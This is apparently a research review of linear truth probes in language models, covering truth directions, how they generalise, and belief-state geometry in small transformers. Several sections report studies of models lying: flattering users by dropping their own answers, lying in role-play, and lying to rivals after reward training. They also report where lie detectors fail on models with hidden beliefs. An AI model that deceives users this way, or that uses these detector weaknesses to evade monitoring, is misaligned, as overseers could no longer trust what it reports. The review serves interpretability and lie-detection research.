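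Vicidomini found an especially clear reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini measured it with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly reversed. A direction found from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on negated ones.

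Bürger and colleagues estimated G and P for LLaMA3-8B by least squares, using six topics and their negations. Probes that used G reached about 94% accuracy on topics left out of training. The team also tested a detector built on G in role-play scenarios where the model plays a character with a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. The detector classified 95% of 104 clear-cut replies correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. These results are a strong reply to the objection about negation, though the set of lies was small and came from one model.

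### Does the count stop at two?

Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of true and false statements on each topic and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. Two directions, close to G and P, accounted for just over 60% of the variation. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third direction of comparable importance.

However, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable after G and P were removed from the activations, so the topic evidently has its own features that correlate with truth. Directions trained on statements joined by "and" also still worked on other compound statements after this removal. G and P therefore seem to be the largest parts of the truth signal but not all of it.

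A single direction misses more when the statements are more varied. Vicidomini compared one direction, found from pairs of true and false statements, with a logistic probe that could use every dimension. On 45 pairs of common facts, the direction scored 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On a mixture of two public datasets, the direction scored only 0.638, while the probe scored 0.841. The scores fell partly because the model doesn't know some of the facts. But on the harder of the individual datasets tested, where the model could state only about a third of the facts, the gap between the two methods was just 0.06. Much of the larger gap on the mixture is therefore probably because the best direction differs between kinds of fact.

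Reversals can also come from the question the model is asked. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and fitted a direction to the activations just before the reply. The direction's average AUROC was 0.815, but it fell to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. On questions about whether a response was safe, the same change reduced the AUROC to 0.480.

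They corrected this without more labels. They gave the model the same input under different instructions, subtracted one activation from the other, and found the few directions (typically eight) along which these differences were concentrated. Removing the part of the probe that lay in the subspace spanned by these directions raised its AUROC from 0.650 to 0.802 for correctness and from 0.480 to 0.891 for safety. Removing a random subspace of the same size didn't help. In the earlier example, this is like removing P from G + P, which leaves G.

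### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, carried out the broadest of these tests, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They covered five types of truth and built two further datasets for lying:

| Domain | True or honest case | False or dishonest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
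| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling it not wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | The model gives its own answer, which the user happens to share | The model drops its own answer to agree with the user |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement, after an instruction to play a dishonest person | A true statement, after the same instruction |

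For the sycophantic cases, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions to establish its own answers. They then asked the same questions with a biography of the user attached, such as one describing a Stanford physics professor who is confident that the answer is A. The honest and dishonest versions of a question share the same biography and differ only in the answer the user prefers and the answer the model gives. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to suit the user in 8.5% of cases.

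Logistic probes were trained on the residual stream at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply instead of taken from only the last one. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying.

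The inverted-expectations dataset counts a true statement as a lie, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on it. A probe that tracked whether the statement was what the user had asked for would score close to 1. In most of the original training data, true statements were also what the user had asked for, because the prompt was "Please tell me a fact". The probe's actual score, near 0.55, fits neither description. A probe trained on the inverted cases scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, which suggests it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

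A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Liu, Chen and colleagues had earlier looked for such a shared boundary in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Ying and colleagues report that Liu and Chen's probes lost around 25% accuracy on new data when trained on one dataset, but generalised well when trained on more than 40.

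Ying and colleagues argue from these results and the later experiments that both sides of the dispute are partly right. They hypothesise that activation space contains some directions that mark truth in every domain, some that mark it in several, and some that mark it in only one.

### Comparing two probe directions

For most pairs of domains in the study, the two probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, even when each worked almost perfectly on the other's data. The cosine of the angle between them, the usual measure of similarity, was close to 0, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. One might expect a cosine close to 1 if the two domains shared a truth direction.

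The ordinary cosine misleads because it gives every dimension equal weight. Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in this data lay along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ wildly along the others without ever disagreeing about a statement. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine:

similarity = aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which gives how much the activations vary along each direction and how variation along one direction is related to variation along another.

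The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 25) ÷ 26, or −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, and the two dimensions don't vary together, the covariance-weighted similarity is (100 − 0.25) ÷ (100 + 0.25), or 0.995. The probes would give almost identical scores on this data.

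Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC. The ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56. The close fit is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates the test cases almost perfectly, another whose scores closely follow it must separate them well too. The measure therefore describes agreement between probes without explaining it, but it does show that a near-zero ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate kinds of truth.

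*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared separate probes for "is true" and "is false" and found that their directions spanned about two dimensions, whereas exact opposites would span only one. Its measures compare the raw directions, so some of the difference could lie in dimensions along which the activations hardly vary.

### What transfer and joint training leave open

A probe trained on one domain can fail on another even when the two share a truth direction, as the table of negations shows. The probe along G + P gets every negation wrong, yet G is present in all four activations and perfectly separates the true statements from the false ones. Training on affirmative statements alone gives no reason to prefer G to G + P, and G + P produces larger scores.

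The success of a joint probe is just as easy to overinterpret. Suppose that truth changes the activations only along a direction F for factual statements, and only along a perpendicular direction Y for replies to a user who wants agreement. If both directions have length 1, a probe along F + Y can score every honest case at 1 and every dishonest case at −1, even though the two domains share no truth direction. More generally, a single probe can read every domain as long as no domain's direction is a combination of the others'. Testing on new examples from the same domains can rule out memorisation, but a probe along F + Y would pass that test too.

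True statements count as lies in the inverted cases, so a probe direction that works in every domain cannot be tracking literal truth alone. It may track something closer to honesty by the standards of each situation, or whatever combination of features fits the labels.

### Removing directions

To get better evidence, Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, removed its direction from all the activations, trained a new joint probe on the result, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other, and each separated true from false in every domain. In the example with F and Y, removing F + Y would leave no second direction that worked in both domains, so finding five indicates more sharing than the simplest patchwork allows. But if each domain had several directions of its own, adding them across domains could still produce several directions that work in every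 domain.

After also removing directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions still worked in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere. This is good evidence that some information about truth is specific to one domain, because it remained after they removed the more general directions.

In another experiment, the researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth, then trained new probes on each domain. The new probes detected the erased type no better than chance, while probes for the other types still worked in their own domains. But some of those probes no longer transferred to some domains they had handled before, and these losses depended on which type had been erased. The researchers then fitted a model that divided the truth signal among subspaces shared by different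 sets of domains. The best fit gave the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to one universal subspace or to subspaces specific to single domains.

These experiments show how information about truth overlaps, as far as linear probes can detect it. The researchers changed saved activations and then trained new probes on them, so the results don't show what the model would do without those directions.

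### How chat training changes the geometry

Some of the separation between factual truth and sycophancy appears to come from post-training, which turns a model that continues text into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on the sycophantic cases. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

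The researchers suggest that this geometric change may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The two changes occur together, but the study didn't test whether one causes the other. The geometric change was also less robust in the Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. Even the base models' 0.74 is far from reliable detection, so post-training seems to have widened an existing gap.

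### Which directions does the model use?

A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them.

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect the answers of Llama-8B, using 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and added a multiple of a truth direction to the output of one MLP. They then measured the change in

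log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

On average, domain-specific directions raised this by 0.05, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The helpful directions worked mostly by making wrong answers less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

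Ying and colleagues suggest that only the specialised directions affect the model's answers, and that the general one is a combination of them that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. If so, a general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for making it more truthful. But the effects are small, and the test favoured the specialised directions, since many of them came from data about facts and all the questions were factual. The direction for sycophancy, which is equally specialised, did more harm than the general one. The team also chose logistic regression for its probes because it detected truth well across domains, but Marks and Tegmark's results show that directions found this way can detect truth well and still steer a model poorly.

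Other experiments suggest that models use fairly general directions when they judge a statement. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, a difference-of-means direction computed only from number comparisons changed how the model labelled Spanish translations, scoring 0.66 for making false statements look true and 1.03 for the reverse. Jang and colleagues found that adding a direction fitted to "Yes" and "No" replies also pushed models towards "correct" when the replies were letters, usually even after the researchers swapped the letters' meanings, so the direction must affect more than the choice of a particular word.

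These results still don't prove that a model normally relies on the direction, because Marks and Tegmark got an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model from a direction that separates likely from unlikely text and is a poor guide to truth. Their experiment also used a different task from the one on Llama-8B. Labelling a finished statement requires the model to judge it, whereas answering a question mainly requires it to retrieve a name or a date. A general truth direction might matter for judging but hardly at all for retrieving. Nobody has yet settled this by steering one model on both tasks with general and specialised directions found by the same method.

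## Does a truth direction show what the model itself believes?

Most truth probes learn from human-supplied labels that record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. When the facts are simple and well known, true statements also sound more plausible than false ones, people assert them more often, and a capable model will usually believe them. A probe that detected any of these properties could do as well on the training examples as one that detected truth.

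"The capital of Australia is Sydney" separates them, because it is false but many people believe it:

| What the probe tracks | Expected reading for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" |
| --- | --- |
| Truth | False |
| Common belief | Closer to true |
| Plausibility | Closer to true, since Sydney is a large Australian city |
| The model's own verdict | False if the model has learned that the capital is Canberra, true if it has learned the mistake |

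When the model is right about a statement, its belief matches the truth, so only statements it gets wrong can show whether a probe detects truth or the model's beliefs. On those statements, a belief probe should disagree with the truth labels, so even a perfect one would score below 100% on a truth test that includes them.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, since models learn largely by imitating human text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead takes its labels from the model's "default belief", defined as the answer that its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently across five samples when it has no incentive to lie. But because the study aims to detect lies about things the model knows, it discards the questions that the model gets wrong, so the remaining labels still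 match the truth.

### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate two things a probe might track, the truth and the answer the model is supposed to give. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets identical labels for both. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that scores an AUROC of *a* for the true bit scores 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

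After reward training, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 at reading the true bit in rival conversations, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could therefore still be decoded when the model lied. The second probe had about twice as many examples and may only have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, so its score doesn't show that the model believed anything. But the first probe's failure means that we can't use near-perfect accuracy on honest conversations to tell whether a probe tracks the truth or the expected answer.

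### Falsehoods that people used to believe

Role-play can help separate what a model says from what a probe measures. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. For each figure, they collected falsehoods the person would have accepted and falsehoods on the same topics the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

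After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's readings for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that people of the period accepted scored 0.86, so the probe was not just tracking what the character would say. When told that many experts disagreed, the model defended only 14% of the false claims, compared with 65% of the true ones.

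A score of 0.43 is still well above that of an ordinary falsehood. Past popularity explains little of this difference, because falsehoods that the character would have rejected scored nearly as high. The probe may classify unusual claims less clearly than the plain facts it was trained on.

Within each role, the model was more likely to defend claims with higher readings. It defended about 7% of claims whose readings were one standard deviation below the mean, and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. But a more intensive form of character training raised the share of false beliefs that the model defended to 62%, while their readings rose by only 0.12. Either the probe misses some of what the model treats as true, or a model can learn to defend claims that it represents as false.

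### Statements about places that don't exist

A probe with two classes labels every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third class, "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the statement and its negation. Their examples use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the model can't have learned the answer.

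One study tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Standard two-class probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even though they could abstain. Separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", trained on the vectors at all tokens instead of only the last, did better and generalised better to new subjects.

The researchers also tested whether the direction for "true" affected the model's output. They shifted the activation just before the last part of a statement, such as the name of the country, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending. They compared this with the change for a random ending of the same length, because the shift might raise or lower the probability of all endings. The effect specific to the correct ending was 0.44 standard deviations for their direction and 0.16 for a difference-of-means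 direction.

The third class solves only part of the problem with labels. If a model has never learned where a real town is, people still label a statement about the town's location as true or false. The "neither" detector could also be responding to unfamiliar names rather than to a lack of support for the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that the detector needs testing on more natural gaps in a model's knowledge.

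### Evidence and irrelevant text

If a probe reads beliefs, its readings should change only with relevant evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this by placing a premise before the statement being probed. For example, the model might read that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes a picture, and then read the claim "The children are wet".

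On school science questions, a logistic probe for Llama2-7b gave an average reading of 0.50 to answers with no premises. Supporting premises raised this to 0.78, and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24. The researchers then replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, and calculated

error = |change caused by irrelevant text| ÷ |change caused by the real premise|

If the real premise moves a reading from 0.50 to 0.75 and random characters move it to 0.70, the error is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8. This probe's errors were 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so irrelevant text moved its readings about as much as evidence did. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced the errors to 0.52 and 0.58. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the choice of probe, but irrelevant text still moved the readings more than half as much as evidence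 did.

They also tried premises that the text labelled *incorrect*. This label should remove or reverse a premise's influence if the reading depends on what the text asserts, but make no difference if the reading depends on the model's own judgement of the premise. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B was more sensitive to the label in its later layers than the base version was. A reading that changes with the label may be closer to a supposition adopted from the text than to a settled belief.

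In their most informative experiment, they pushed the premise's activations towards "false" in Llama2-13b. The probe's readings fell for statements that followed from the premise, by about ten percentage points at most, and rose for statements that contradicted it. If later tokens had merely copied the shift, both readings would have fallen, so the direction seems to play some part in how the model relates one statement to another. But they measured the effect only with a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would have changed.

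### Judging a statement and giving an answer

These experiments concern statements that the model reads. Poulis and colleagues distinguish them from studies of whether the model's own answers are correct. The difference matters because when a model answers a question, its internal state may reflect how well it recalled the answer. A probe could use this to predict a mistake even if nothing in the model marks that answer as false.

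An early study of the gap between probes and answers was *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and a linear probe was right 71.0% of the time. On general yes/no questions, the gap was less than one point. Some researchers had compared such gaps to lying. Liu and colleagues divided the disagreements into three kinds:

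- In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the model's answers do well on different questions.
- In what earlier work called deception, both are confident, but only the probe is right.

The last kind was common only for the set of claims, where the probe also made many mistakes. Most of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The comparison also favoured the probes, which had trained on many labelled examples while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 4.0 and 6.9 points on two of the three datasets.

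*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) studied longer, free-form responses. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal for whether the answer was correct was strongest at "Hartford". For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. A probe at the end of the question already scored 0.76, before the model had written anything, so part of the signal must concern whether the model can answer the question at all.

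The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some types of error, including questions that the model usually got wrong. Since all 30 answers respond to the same question, the probe needs information about the particular answer, not only the question, to select well among them. However, the probes transferred poorly to new kinds of task, where they rarely did better than a measure based on the model's output probabilities.

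*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge. It measures knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score. If a scoring method ranks the only right answer above three of four wrong ones, knowledge is 0.75. Knowledge is hidden if scores computed from the model's internal activations give a higher value on this measure than any scores based on its output probabilities.

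The internal score was 40% higher on average across about 1,700 questions, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, such as who wrote a book. Because those questions were different, it could not have memorised the answers, but it may have learned to combine clues that the model itself never puts together.

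### The geometry of correctness

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia registers the mistake. The researchers gave 11 models questions with right or wrong answers, mainly from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models didn't write these answers, so the study is closer to research on how models process statements they read than its emphasis on confidence suggests.

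Probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97, while methods based on the models' output probabilities or on repeated answers scored at most 0.64 in the four models compared. A simple rule that averages the activations for right answers and for wrong answers, then checks which average a new case is closer to, worked about as well as a trained probe. The rule worked best in a subspace of two to eight dimensions. In GPT-2, going from 3 dimensions to 32 lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.62. Extra dimensions add noise when examples are limited, so these figures show how many dimensions help a probe with this much data, not how many carry information about correctness.

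Steering Qwen2-7B towards "correct" lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and steering it the other way raised the rate to 61%, while random directions had almost no effect. Erasing the direction reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, which shows that the probes needed it but doesn't show that the model did. In five models, the researchers swapped parts of the activations between right and wrong answers to see how many dimensions were needed to reverse the predicted correctness. Swapping one to five dimensions worked best.

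But the wrong answers in TruthfulQA tend to be popular misconceptions, so a probe that detects them would also do well. Probes trained on this dataset alone averaged only 0.39 to 0.66 on three ordinary question sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored below chance, although new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues attribute this to correctness lying along different directions in different datasets, but a probe that partly detects misconceptions would produce the same pattern. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models tested, which a probe that detects only misconceptions couldn't achieve. Even so, the high scores on TruthfulQA alone are weak evidence that a model that answers "Sydney" internally represents that answer as wrong.

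### Belief-like states or useful correlates?

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief come in degrees, which helps the case that probes reveal belief-like states. Probes are accurate on familiar kinds of statement. Their readings have some coherence, since they shift in the right direction in response to evidence, and they mostly stay the same when a model plays a role. Changing the readings affects related readings and, to a small extent, the model's answers, which is some evidence of use. On this view, the failures are what we should expect if probes measure something real but do so imprecisely. The case is weakest on uniformity, since probes often need training on several kinds of question before they transfer.

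Sceptics can accept all these results and still deny that the probe has found a belief. Representing plausibility, common opinion and the answer that a situation calls for helps a network predict text. A probe trained on truth labels can combine these into a good predictor of truth, even if the model never combines them itself. The sceptics' case is strongest where researchers have checked a model's beliefs by other means. Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs in *Did you lie?*. These beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. All the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

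A control task can rule out one explanation for a probe's success, that the probe itself has learned the task. Researchers could give each city an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to read it, and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. If the probe read these labels as well as it reads truth, its success on truth would be weak evidence of how the model represents truth. The simple rule based on averages makes this explanation unlikely for correctness, because the rule reached 90% of its full-data AUROC with only 25 labelled examples from GPT-2. But the control task doesn't distinguish truth from plausibility, since the activations may represent both.

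Interventions can show whether a model uses a direction, but not what the direction represents, since Marks and Tegmark could also change a model's verdicts with a direction that tracks how likely a text is. A better test would use mistakes that the model makes consistently. If a model believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, a direction for its own verdicts should mark that claim as true, and shifting the model's representation of the claim towards "false" should also make the model less likely to say that Australia's parliament meets in Sydney.

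## What shape does a belief under uncertainty take in small trained models?

A truth direction gives each statement a single score, which is not enough to represent uncertainty among several possibilities. For a large language model, nobody knows what the right score would be either. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a small transformer to predict the output of a simple random process they designed. They can then calculate the probability an ideal observer would assign to each possibility after each token, and check whether the model's activations contain the same probabilities.

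### Keeping track of a hidden state

Most of these experiments use hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few states. At each step it outputs a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Zero-One-Random, a process that cycles through three states in order. S0 outputs 0, S1 outputs 1, and SR outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who knows these rules but starts watching partway through has to work out which state the process is in.

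The observer's belief is a list of three probabilities, for S0, S1 and SR in that order. Each token x has a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i will output x and move to state j:

| Current state | Row of T(0) | Row of T(1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| S1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| SR | (½, 0, 0) | (½, 0, 0) |

When a token x arrives, the observer multiplies the old belief by T(x) and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

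new belief = (old belief × T(x)) ÷ (sum of the entries of old belief × T(x))

If the observer starts with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees a 1, S0 contributes nothing because it never outputs 1. S1 passes its 1/3 to SR, and SR passes half of its 1/3 to S0. The product is (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by its sum of 1/2 gives the new belief, (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 comes next, the product is (1/3, 1/3, 0), and dividing by its sum of 2/3 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0).

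We can plot these beliefs on a simplex, which for three states is a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the closer a point is to a corner, the more probable that state is. The starting belief is at the centre. After the 1, the belief is two-thirds of the way along the edge from S0 to SR. After the 0, it is halfway along the edge between S0 and S1.

Different points on the triangle can give the same odds for the next token:

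| Tokens seen | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the next two are both 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A model that stored only its next-token odds would treat these three cases alike and make worse predictions one step later. Training a model to predict one token at a time therefore favours keeping track of more than the next token.

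### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three matching tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then outputs the token that matches its state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. An observer who sees only the tokens can never be certain of the state. After one A, the probability of the A state is 0.85, and after two it is about 0.97. If a B follows, the probabilities become roughly 0.54 for the A state, 0.42 for B and 0.04 for C.

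Each of the three tokens moves every point of the triangle by its own fixed rule, and the same three rules apply at every step. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences therefore produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Such an intricate shape is unlikely to appear in a network's activations by accident, so looking for it is a good test of whether the network encodes these beliefs.

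The researchers trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 dimensions on sequences of ten tokens. It was given only the tokens and trained to predict the next one. They then ran every possible sequence through it, saved the final-layer activations a, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant vector c that made Wa + c as close as possible to the correct belief. The plotted values of Wa + c formed the fractal.

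A regression with 64 inputs might produce a shape that isn't in the activations, so the researchers ran several controls. When they assigned the correct beliefs to the wrong sequences, the best linear map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training and became sharper as the model's predictions improved.

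Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, followed this last pattern through much longer training. In 16 models trained ten times longer, prediction error and the error in the beliefs read from the activations kept falling together. But in one model trained a hundred times longer, the belief error eventually rose a little and then seemed to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the exact probabilities for this process, so the model may have been settling on a slightly different representation that it could compute. The study shows that the two errors fall together, but not that better internal beliefs cause better predictions.

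Reading a belief accurately from a model's activations isn't always evidence that the model learned it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four states and six tokens. A linear map from the activations accounted for 78% to 93% of the variation in the correct beliefs, depending on how clearly the tokens revealed the state. But a map from an untrained transformer did about equally well, and one from just the last four tokens did as well or better. The correct belief depends mostly on recent tokens, and even an untrained network carries some information about those.

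This weakens the general case for learned beliefs less than it might seem to. Those models were trained only until their predictions came reasonably close to the ideal, whereas Shai and colleagues trained theirs for a million steps. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) also compared trained and untrained networks, on Mess3 and two other processes, and the untrained ones fitted the correct beliefs badly. The detailed fractal does seem to come from training, but a high score on a simpler process needs to be compared with an untrained network's score.

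### A belief that no single layer contains

In Mess3, the next-token odds largely determine the belief, so the fractal can't show whether the model tracks anything beyond the next token. Shai and colleagues tested this with a second process, Random-Random-XOR, which repeatedly outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where the process is in this cycle gives 0 and 1 equal chances before either random bit, but expects different things afterwards in each case.

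This process has five hidden states, and an ideal observer can have 36 different beliefs about them, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The researchers could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the final one. But when they joined the activations from all the layers into one vector, a linear map recovered the 36 beliefs well.

The researchers also measured the distances between beliefs in the model's representation. The distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these distances (an R² of 0.95), while the distances between next-token odds explained only 31%. The comparison probably favours the correct beliefs, since the researchers had fitted the map to them. But if the activations had contained only next-token odds, no map could have separated beliefs that give the same odds.

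It makes sense that the final layer doesn't contain the full belief. At a given position, the model uses that layer only to predict the next token, so the layer can omit distinctions that don't affect the prediction. Later positions may still need those distinctions, but their attention heads can get them from earlier layers. The layers together can therefore contain the full belief, although no single layer does.

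There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. A regression on all the layers has several times as many inputs as a regression on one, so it will fit somewhat better whatever the model has learned. The model also never joins its layers into one vector. Each part reads the residual stream at only one depth, so the regression may put together a belief that no part of the model uses as a whole.

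Accurate prediction also does not require beliefs that a linear map can recover. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation in the trained model is therefore a finding about what training produces.

### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works one token at a time, and each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a single-layer transformer works around this difference on versions of Mess3.

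They worked out the best belief that a head could build by treating each token separately:

attention's belief = starting belief + sum over the tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

A token's effect shrinks with distance, because the process may have changed state since. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the effect is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. With x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55. Suppose also that each state outputs its favourite token with probability 0.6. One A then raises the probability of the A state by 0.267, from 0.333 to 0.6, and an A one step earlier adds another 0.267 × 0.55, or 0.147. For a run of As, the sum and the exact rule give:

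| Tokens seen | Attention's sum: probability of the A state | Exact probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A, A, A | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The sum is too high because it counts each new A as if the earlier ones had not already made the A state likely.

The trained model behaved much as this formula predicts. The head copied a vector from each token that pointed towards one corner of a triangle, depending on whether the token was an A, a B or a C. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and fell by about the predicted factor at each step. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the formula but not the correct beliefs. The MLP then stretched some regions and compressed others so that the result closely matched the correct shape. The researchers could not fully describe what the MLP does.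 The formula worked best when the favourite token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

In this model, the head and the MLP produce the belief together. The attention step sometimes needs more than one head. If x = 0.5, the process always leaves its current state, so an A one step ago is evidence against the A state now, while an A two steps ago is evidence for it. The factor 1 − 3x is −0.5, so a token's effect changes sign with each step of distance. Attention weights can't be negative, and models with one head learned a distorted shape and made worse predictions. In models with two heads, one head handled the even distances and the other the odd ones, and they wrote vectors in opposite directions.

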